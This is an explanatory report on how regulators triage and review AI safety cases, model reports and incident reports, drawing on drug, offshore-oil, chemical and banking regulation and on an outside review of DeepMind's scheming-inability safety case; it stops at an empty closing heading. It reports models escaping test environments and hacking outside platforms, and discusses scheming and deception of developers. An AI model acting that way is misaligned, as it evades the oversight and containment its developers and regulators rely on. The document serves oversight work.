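# How regulators review AI safety cases, technical submissions and standards drafts

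## What regulators receive, and who reads it

Governments oversee advanced AI largely by reading documents. A company that trains a powerful model writes down what the model can do, what could go wrong and which precautions it has taken, then sends some version of this to a public body, where a small number of officials read it. A submission is any document that a public body receives like this to read and act on. Most submissions come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws define these as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

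### The submissions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea came to AI from older industries. Energy, petrochemical and transport firms once showed that their systems were safe by following design rules, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make firms think through the safety of their own systems, and safety cases developed as the alternative. A safety case has four parts: an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer has the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

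The same paper sketches a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, and the evidence includes test results and a report by outside testers. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. Neither the EU's rules nor the laws of California and New York require a document called a safety case, though the EU's model report contains something close to one.

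The Safety and Security Model Report, or model report, is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way to meet binding obligations under the EU AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the models it was meant for. The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the signatory to describe the model, justify in detail why its risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also supply all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive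 up to 15 business days (about three weeks) after the model's release, provided that the company sends an interim version containing the justification without delay.

A safety framework, a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing risk, is broader than either of these. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had all published one by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote, before the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, required large frontier developers to do so. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. New York's law has nearly the same list but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles"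 each topic, a difference in wording that may matter to a reviewer.

Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and here the definitions matter as much as the deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage
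- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A break-in like this, in which nobody is hurt, would seem to fall under California's definition only if the model deceived its developer or caused catastrophic damage. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law to cover monitoring for this kind of conduct.

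Companies also use powerful models in-house before, or instead of, releasing them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule; in New York, the agency must agree to the change. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records law, so there are no public examples. Cal OES's page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, SB 53's formal name, offers only the portal for submitting them. Both laws require the agency to review developers' incident reports, but neither requires it to review the summaries.

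A consultation comment is advice that a company, a campaign group or a private citizen sends when a public body asks for views. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies, in order N-9-26, to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic sent proposals on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October; the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares them. Anthropic proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, while OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms.

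A standards draft is a proposed technical specification. In the EU, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these drafts in committees that include company engineers. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC opened one such draft, prEN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, to public comment in October 2025.

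| Submission | Sender | When due | Legal duty | The agency's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Developer | Before a major decision, such as release | None by that name | None fixed; may use it as evidence |
| Model report | Signatory of the EU Code | By market release; then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Code voluntary, AI Act binding | May act on it; no approval step |
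| Safety framework | Large frontier developer (US states); signatory (EU) | States: published, with yearly review. EU: within five business days of its confirmation | Yes in the states; through the Code in the EU | No approval; may act on breaches |
| Incident report | Frontier developer (US states); signatory (EU) | California 15 days, New York 72 hours, both 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; EU 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Yes in the states; through the Code in the EU | States must review it; all may act on it |
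| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or on another schedule | Yes in California and New York | Files it; may act on it |
| Consultation comment | Anyone | By the deadline of the call | No | May act on it |
| Standards draft | Standards body | At the comment and final stages | No | Commission decides whether to cite the final text |

### The readers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The drafting chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the Act's heaviest duties. They also warned that the threshold for these duties, 10^25 operations in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

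The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. It has no regulation to enforce, as the same chairs remarked, so developers give it access by agreement and it cannot block a release.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Who is Arvind Raman?* in the Financial Express, it belongs to the Commerce Department, and its scientists examine unreleased models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

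In California, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares the state for fires and earthquakes. Cal OES may forward incident reports to other parts of government. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The attorney general enforces the law in court, and Cal OES does not impose penalties itself.

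In New York, a new office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will receive submissions and can write rules, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also comes closer to requiring a licence than any of the other state laws covered here, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute lists names, addresses, owners and contact people for that statement, and nothing about safety, though the office can require more.

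Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will send summaries on internal use to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency named in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Incident reports will go to both that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

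### Information asymmetry

All these officials face information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows more about its systems than they know or can find out. The developer has the model, the training records, the logs of every test (including any that the report omits) and the engineers who can explain an odd result, while the official has the report and perhaps a handful of samples.

SB 53 starts from this gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. How much those bodies can verify depends partly on what they receive. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from documents it publishes under SB 53, but it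 must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what it removed and why. The EU AI Office receives frameworks unredacted, and model reports too unless national security law forbids it, but even an unredacted report contains only what the developer chose to write down.

### Three kinds of checking

Reviewing a submission can mean three different jobs. The first is to check that the document is complete, by comparing it with the list of things it must contain. The second is to check that its argument holds, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if every statement in the document were true. The third is to check that its facts are true, which usually requires something from outside the document, such as raw logs, access to the model or a repeat of the test.

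Suppose a fictional company, Alder, files a model report on its new model. The report has every section the EU Code lists. Its central claim is that the model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, because it scored 31 per cent on a test of laboratory virology, below the company's limit of 50. An annex mentions that the testers switched web search off, although the product description, forty pages earlier, lists it as a feature.

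An official with a checklist would approve this report in an afternoon. A biologist would object after reading the annex, because a score without web search is poor evidence about a product that has it. Alder also doesn't explain why danger begins at 50 per cent rather than 30. The argument therefore fails even if every figure is correct. But suppose the 31 per cent is also wrong, because the testers used an earlier version of the model and the version on sale scores 58. Even an expert couldn't discover that from the report without seeing the logs or having the test run again.

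Completeness is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because they only need to know what a company promised to publish and then look for it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

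Audits can blur the distinction between following a safety framework and having an adequate one. Those in the Illinois law will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with a lax framework could pass such an audit. OpenAI's October letter to California separated the two matters, with a yearly audit of whether a company follows its published rules and a technical assessment of its safety evidence and safeguards.

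New York's penalties also appear not to cover a complete and truthful filing that makes a bad argument. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to file a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and an official can find that justification inadequate.

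## Sorting submissions and choosing what to read in depth

If an agency receives more submissions than its staff can read, some will go unread whether or not it has a rule for choosing. Triage means sorting submissions by risk and quality to decide which get a full review, which get a short one and which go back to the sender. In a basic procedure, the agency logs each submission, checks it against a template of required contents, and returns it if something essential is missing. It scores the rest by risk and uses the score to decide how deeply to review each one. The lightest review is the completeness check alone. In the fullest, specialists test the whole argument, which takes far longer.

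### Logging and templates

Logging is clerical work, but a good log can catch problems. It should record which version of a model the company tested and which version it sells. Alder, the invented company whose virology score came from an earlier version of its model, would have exposed the mismatch on the first day by filling in both fields honestly. The log must also link related documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU Code requires a company to follow its first incident report with updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight documents.

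The agency then has to decide how strictly to prescribe the format of submissions. California mostly leaves it to companies. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for companies' disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A free format lets a company build the argument that suits its model, but it makes omissions hard to spot and companies hard to compare. A fixed template makes both tasks easier but leaves less room to fit the argument to the model, and a company can fill in every heading and still argue badly, as Alder did.

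A reasonable compromise is a short front section in a fixed format, followed by an argument in whatever form the company likes. The front section would list, for each test, the model version, the tools switched on, and the score that counts as dangerous and why. Alder would then have had to write "web search: off in the test, on in the product" on a single line. Software can do part of the checking once the facts are in fixed fields.

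Page limits are harder to get right. Long submissions favour the sender, and some legal scholars argue that a company can gain influence over an agency by overwhelming it with information. But limiting the main text tends to push material into annexes, where Alder had already put its admission about web search. A limit helps only if the agency also specifies which facts must appear in the main text.

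An agency can also require a summary of the submission's weakest points. The EU Code comes close to this: it calls for the conditions under which the company's justification would fail. Because the company picks which weaknesses to mention, an official can't treat the list as complete. But the list puts the company on record, and an official who finds a serious weakness missing from it has good reason to read the rest of the submission more closely.

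### Sending back incomplete submissions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long-standing rule for returning incomplete applications. A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit evidence of the drug's safety, efficacy and quality, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency can issue a refuse-to-file letter. The test, set out in an FDA procedure manual, is whether the application lacks required information "on its face", and reviewers weigh the number and seriousness of the gaps. Companies get 30 of the 60 days to supply missing parts, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

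FDA staff later examined a decade of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). The agency had refused 98 of 2,475 applications between 2008 and 2017, or 4 per cent. Of the 644 reasons they counted, 84.5 per cent concerned scientific content, such as missing evidence that the drug worked, and the rest concerned organisation or legal form. A completeness check of this kind therefore needs someone who knows the subject well enough to see what is missing. About a quarter of the letters mentioned earlier FDA advice that the company had ignored.

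The refusals seem to have been mostly sound. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, typically after six months' work, and the FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019. Companies had not resubmitted another 37, a median of six years after the refusal letter. Four companies used their right to insist on a full review of the original application, and the FDA approved none of them. That is a small sample, but it gives no sign that the agency was turning away good applications. Chahal and colleagues looked only at refused applications, so their study can't show how many weak ones the FDA accepted for review.

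The FDA has since published the checklists its staff use for this decision, to reduce the number of incomplete applications, according to RAPS's *FDA publishes NDA filing checklist to avoid application derailments*. This should save both the agency and applicants time. It also makes completeness a weaker sign of quality, because any competent company can now produce a complete application.

AI regulators can't copy the rule directly. A drug company may not sell its drug until the FDA approves it, so a refusal costs it months of sales. The EU's model reports don't need approval, so if the AI Office sent Alder's report back, Alder could go on selling the model and the Office would know less about it. A better rule would be to keep the incomplete report, read what is there and demand the rest by a fixed date. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to fine a provider that ignores a formal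 demand for information or answers it incompletely (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### When everything arrives at once

Britain's offshore regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had to read every safety case it received. In July 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Parliament later required a safety case for every installation in British waters. Operators of existing installations had to submit theirs by 30 November 1993. HSE then had two years to assess them, after which operating without an accepted case would be illegal.

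A minister told Parliament that 215 offshore safety cases had come in, all but one of them on time (Hansard, *Offshore safety*). HSE later put the number at 216. Shell had to write 29 of them, each 300 to 400 pages long, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994). If the others were as long, the total was roughly 65,000 to 86,000 pages.

HSE could still choose the order in which it read the cases. It agreed with the industry on 64 "exemplar" cases to read first, so that every company had early experience of an assessment, and then asked each company to apply the lessons to its other cases before HSE read those. Hudson, in *NEW SAFETY RULES CHALLENGE U.K. OPERATORS, REGULATORS*, described the system from inside HSE a year after it began. HSE quickly screened each case for sufficient information, then sent it to specialists in different topics,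 with a case manager in charge. At first the specialists assessed too much, sometimes duplicated one another's work, and sent so many formal queries that the paperwork caused confusion. HSE then told them to raise problems by telephone or in a meeting, and to write formally only if that failed.

HSE also sorted its formal queries by seriousness. A level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the company resolved the issue, and a level 2 note meant that the issue might prevent acceptance. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that HSE had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes by March 1995. In a limited sample, about 10 per cent of notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clarifications and extra information in equal measure. That share seems low, but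 some of the changes were large and cost up to about £8 million. HSE also argued that companies had prepared more carefully because they knew that it would read their cases closely. This effect is plausible, though HSE could not measure it.

By the end of March 1995, HSE had completed 92 of a planned 118 assessments and accepted 89 cases. Eight months later it had accepted 225 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Well over half of these, 136, came in the last third of the two years. The exemplars were supposed to speed up acceptances like this, but hurried reading would too, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

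HSE refused none of the cases, and it accepted many on the basis of promised improvements. But the process filtered out more than the number of refusals suggests. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after HSE objected that the owner had not shown the risks to be tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

Reviewers missed other problems. One accepted case took credit for explosion relief (openings that let the pressure of a blast escape) based on the platform's original drawings. The operator had since modified the platform and installed new plant, which put the risk estimate in doubt. The case was complete and may well have been coherent, but it was out of date. This came to light only after acceptance, when HSE had begun to compare what the cases described with what was on site.

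HSE also received 13 safety cases for installations still at the design stage, and some came too late for its comments to have much effect. HSE thought this was partly because a company can't describe a design in detail until it has settled most of it. AI model reports have a similar problem when the full version arrives three weeks after the model's release.

### Reading a sample

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has received more dossiers than it could read. EU law requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import, with data showing how to use them safely, and by 2019 they had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers. ECHA had to check at least 5 per cent of them. About a third of those it checked did not comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019), and the EU raised the minimum to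 20 per cent. ECHA had to meet the new minimum by the end of 2023 for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, and by 2027 for smaller volumes.

ECHA met the overall target early. By the end of 2023 it had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 per cent of full registrations, JD Supra reported. By the end of 2025 the figure was 16,100, or 23.5 per cent, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, so more than three quarters had still not had a compliance check after 17 years. ECHA groups registrations to check many at once. Its 214 checks in 2025 covered nearly 1,200 registrations, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*.

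A quota like this sets how much the agency reads but not which dossiers it picks. ECHA has recently picked those with suspected gaps in their data. According to the European Commission (2019), it also planned in 2019 to screen every dossier submitted by the 2018 deadline and to open compliance checks on at least 30 per cent of substances, including hazardous ones. Picking suspicious dossiers finds more faults per hour of work, but their failure rate is a poor guide to the rest, so the agency can't easily tell how bad the unread dossiers are. Random selection finds fewer faults, but it lets the agency estimate the failure rate among unread dossiers, and no company can be sure of avoiding a check. It seems sensible to spend most of the effort on suspected problems and keep a fixed share for random picks.

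Random selection would suit California's quarterly summaries of internal use, which Cal OES has no duty to review. Suppose Cal OES read a random fifth of them in depth. A company with the same problem in all four of a year's summaries would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of them was read in depth. Over two years, the chance would fall to 17 per cent. Random selection would therefore be a useful deterrent against persistent problems but a weak one against a problem that appears only once.

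The case for sampling whole documents is weaker for EU model reports. If only 5 to 15 companies have to file them, as the Code's drafting chairs assumed, the AI Office should at least skim every report. It could then sample within each report by choosing one test at random and examining it thoroughly.

### Reading everything and still taking years

US bank regulators had a small number of long submissions to review. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the largest banks to file resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told 11 of them that their second-round plans were inadequate. The plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would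 behave in a crisis. Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, complained that the plans ran to thousands of pages but offered no credible path through bankruptcy without public support.

These plans were complete, but it took expert readers to see that their assumptions were bad. Even then, the banks received only a warning. The FDIC's board judged the plans "not credible", but the law allowed sanctions only if the Federal Reserve made the same finding, and it did not. The banks had until July 2015 to submit better plans.

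In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected five plans, including one from Wells Fargo. In November 2014 they had told the bank that its previous plan provided a basis for an orderly bankruptcy. The first review may have missed something, or the standard may have risen in between. Either way, a favourable review was not a safe reason to read the bank's next plan lightly.

### Incident reports

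Incident reports need faster sorting because some describe dangers that are still unfolding. In California, much of the sorting happens before Cal OES sees anything, because the developer first judges whether an event meets SB 53's narrow definition. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold that would cover the AI hacking incidents of 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state's recommendations of 18 November would expand incident reporting. It also mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so a lower threshold could give Cal OES much more to read.

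In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They advise the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works at Cal OES.

Proposals differ on where to set the threshold for reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that a reporting system should separate reportable incidents from lower-severity events and precursors, meaning events that might have led to something worse. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum's approach gives the agency fewer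 reports to read, but near misses are often the only warning before a disaster. If companies screen them out privately, the agency can't see when three developers have had the same one. Cal OES could accept a one-page form for near misses and require full reports only for other incidents.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* provides a useful model for the order of sorting. A reviewer first checks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is in scope. The next step is to check for a few triggers that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The reviewer then considers whether the event belongs to a wider pattern and rates the harm on a five-level scale. The framework is meant for international emergencies,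 but a state agency could use the same order. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model would probably meet the loss-of-control trigger at once.

### Lighter treatment for signatories

The EU also sorts submissions by whether the company signed the Code of Practice. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get "increased trust", while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail, as Christoph reports. This is partly because officials know the format of a signatory's report, whereas a non-signatory has to explain its own way of meeting the law. The difference in treatment also gives companies a reason to sign.

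ECHA's records slightly support suspicion of companies that opt out. Companies that register the same chemical normally submit data jointly, and when ECHA assessed 13 dossiers from companies that had submitted separately, almost all broke the rules. But the sample is small, and leaving a joint chemical dossier is not much like declining to sign an AI code.

This trust is a poor basis for sorting reports at intake because it depends on the company rather than the model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, and in May 2026 Meta was the most prominent developer that had not. If signatories' reports got a lighter first reading, so would the reports on most of the world's most capable models. The AI Office could instead read every high-risk report in full and show its trust afterwards by sending signatories fewer follow-up questions.

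### Ranking five submissions

Suppose an office has five model reports and time to review two in full. An official skims each report and gives it three scores from 1 to 5. Severity is the harm that could follow if the company's safety argument is wrong. Novelty is how much the model differs from ones the office knows. The third score rates how weak the evidence is, with 5 being the weakest. The office adds the three scores and fully reviews the two reports with the highest totals.

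| Company | Model | Severity | Novelty | Weakness of evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | General assistant, upgraded from a known model | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Birch | Coding agent that works alone for days | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Cedar | Customer-service model from a new company | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Dogwood | Chemistry research assistant | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Elm | Translation model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

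Birch and Cedar get the full reviews, Cedar mainly because its report is poorly prepared, with missing sections and unlabelled charts. Alder's report is clear and well organised, so it ranks fourth and gets only a completeness check, which it passes. No biologist reads its annex about web search, and the most dangerous of the five models passes review.

The ranking was wrong mainly because the official scored the evidence from a skim, so the score measured how well Alder writes. A biologist who had read the annex would have given Alder a 5 for weakness, which would have raised its total to 12 and put it first. Adding the scores made the mistake worse, because a low score for weakness could cancel out a high one for severity.

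One fix is to leave evidence out of the first ranking. On severity and novelty alone, Alder and Birch score 7, Dogwood 6, Cedar 5 and Elm 3. Alder and Birch get the full reviews, and Cedar gets a letter listing its missing sections, which takes the office very little time. However, experts will spend time on some high-severity reports that turn out to be sound. If that takes too much of their time, the office can keep the original formula but have a subject expert score the evidence whenever severity is 5.

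Both repairs fail if the official bases the severity score on the company's own conclusion. An official who accepted Alder's central claim about biological weapons would give Alder a severity score of 1, tying it with the translation model for last place.

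## Reviewing a safety case step by step

The official who skimmed Alder's report could not tell whether the evidence supported the conclusion. A full review should determine whether it does, and safety engineers in older industries have developed methods for this.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, developed a staged review that appears in the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks it for structural faults, such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, and for steps that the company has left unstated. The reviewer criticises the argument itself and audits the evidence only after these checks. Each stage is harder than the one before and depends on it,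 so SCSC advises stopping when an early stage goes badly. The first stage is often difficult because reviewers have to piece the argument together from documents that never set it out.

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International devised a more demanding method, Assurance 2.0. The company lays out its case as a tree, with one top claim resting on smaller claims and the smallest claims resting on evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if true. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines this as one whose authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the verdict. Because nobody can be sure of having reached that point, in practice reviewers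 stop when they know of no credible doubt that would change the conclusion.

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which used Assurance 2.0 to examine a safety case that Google DeepMind had published a year earlier about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

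The six reviewers knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They asked DeepMind to clarify the top claim before they started and let it comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

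### The decision, the claim and the system

A reviewer first needs to know what decision the case supports, because a decision to release a powerful model needs a much stronger argument than a research paper does. The team reviewing the DeepMind case couldn't determine this. The model's public documentation cited the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework described this kind of analysis as exploratory. The reviewers came up with more than a dozen possible purposes, from justifying the release to preventing regulation.

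They chose to judge the case as support for a decision to deploy the model. They therefore looked at how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and how easily anyone could stop it, and concluded that the case needed very rigorous evidence. Treating it as a deployment case was reasonable for a review exercise, but it makes some of their criticisms, such as the one about the lack of a formal hazard log, harsh if DeepMind was only publishing research. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking the company on the first day what the case is meant to support.

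The regulator should also be clear about what it is deciding. EU model reports don't need approval, so an official reading Alder's report is deciding whether to demand more evidence or take action.

Next, the reviewer works out what the top claim means, word by word. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developer intended. The argument in the text was for a narrower claim, that the model could not cause severe harm *by scheming*. The abstract was also more cautious than the diagram, with "almost certainly incapable" in place of "could not".

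DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, and in another paper it left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers thought that without a consensus on that threshold, the company had to say what it meant, because nobody can check a safety claim without knowing which harms it covers. To continue the review, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A regulator shouldn't have to supply the definition, because the company can then reply that it never made the claim under review.

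Then the reviewer must identify which system the claim is about and where people will use it. An AI product usually consists of a model, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and the people and programs that monitor it. The reviewers' diagram of such a system had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only the model.

The setting was also unclear, because DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. But situational awareness and some of the skills needed for stealth also make a model more useful, so the company was probably improving the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observations would lead it to consider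 the case out of date.

### Checking the logic

Two of the reviewers took one branch of the argument each, tested every step and then criticised each other's work.

The basic logic of DeepMind's argument is valid. If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks one of them is enough. But the reviewers argued that a model with only one of these abilities could still do harm. For example, a model with little situational awareness might get the information it needed from people's instructions. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities, and a weak result on either set of tests becomes a serious problem.

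Assurance 2.0 also requires a "side-warrant" at each step, a stated reason why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. The reviewers found that these were missing. DeepMind had also attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. An unstated reason is hard to challenge, and the company's own staff may never have examined it.

Once the argument is clear, the reviewer can check whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to examine, and most of Alder's faults fall under one of them.

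| Test | What the reviewer asks | In Alder's report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence deal with everything in the conclusion? | Alder tested virology but made a claim about all biological weapons |
| Dependency | Are separate pieces of evidence really separate? | A second test with similar questions would add little |
| Definition | Is the claim too vague, or too narrow to be useful? | Alder never defined "serious help" |
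| Directness | Does the evidence bear on the claim itself? | A certificate for Alder's test procedures would not show what the model can do |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this system? | Alder tested an earlier version, with web search off |
| Robustness | Would a small change overturn the conclusion? | A score of 31 passes a limit of 50 but fails a limit of 30 |

SCSC recommends naming the specific fault when writing to the company. Alder can act on "You tested the wrong version", but it might respond to "insufficient argument" by just sending more pages.

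### Listing the defeaters

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote each doubt next to the claim it threatened. Their published list has 20 of these doubts, called defeaters. DeepMind had already raised 10 of them, which is to its credit and shows how much a reviewer can learn from a company's own list of weaknesses. Outside review is useful because it can find doubts the company did not raise, as it did with the other 10.

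Kelly's method distinguishes two ways of attacking an argument. A rebuttal offers evidence that a claim is false. Undercutting accepts the facts but disputes the inference drawn from them. For example, a car doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone points out that it's on a private road. The annex about web search undercuts Alder's argument.

In their boldest rebuttal, the reviewers disputed DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind needed this claim to show that a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which ordinary checks failed and nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012, a bad software release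 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital is not, because its loss was less than half the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a dangerous mistake, but not how well it catches deliberate sabotage. Still, DeepMind made a sweeping claim about what people cannot do, and one clear exception is enough to refute it.

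A reviewer can always think of another defeater, and SCSC warns against demanding a certainty that no safety argument can provide. Reviewers can sensibly limit themselves to doubts that would change the decision.

### Weighing the evidence

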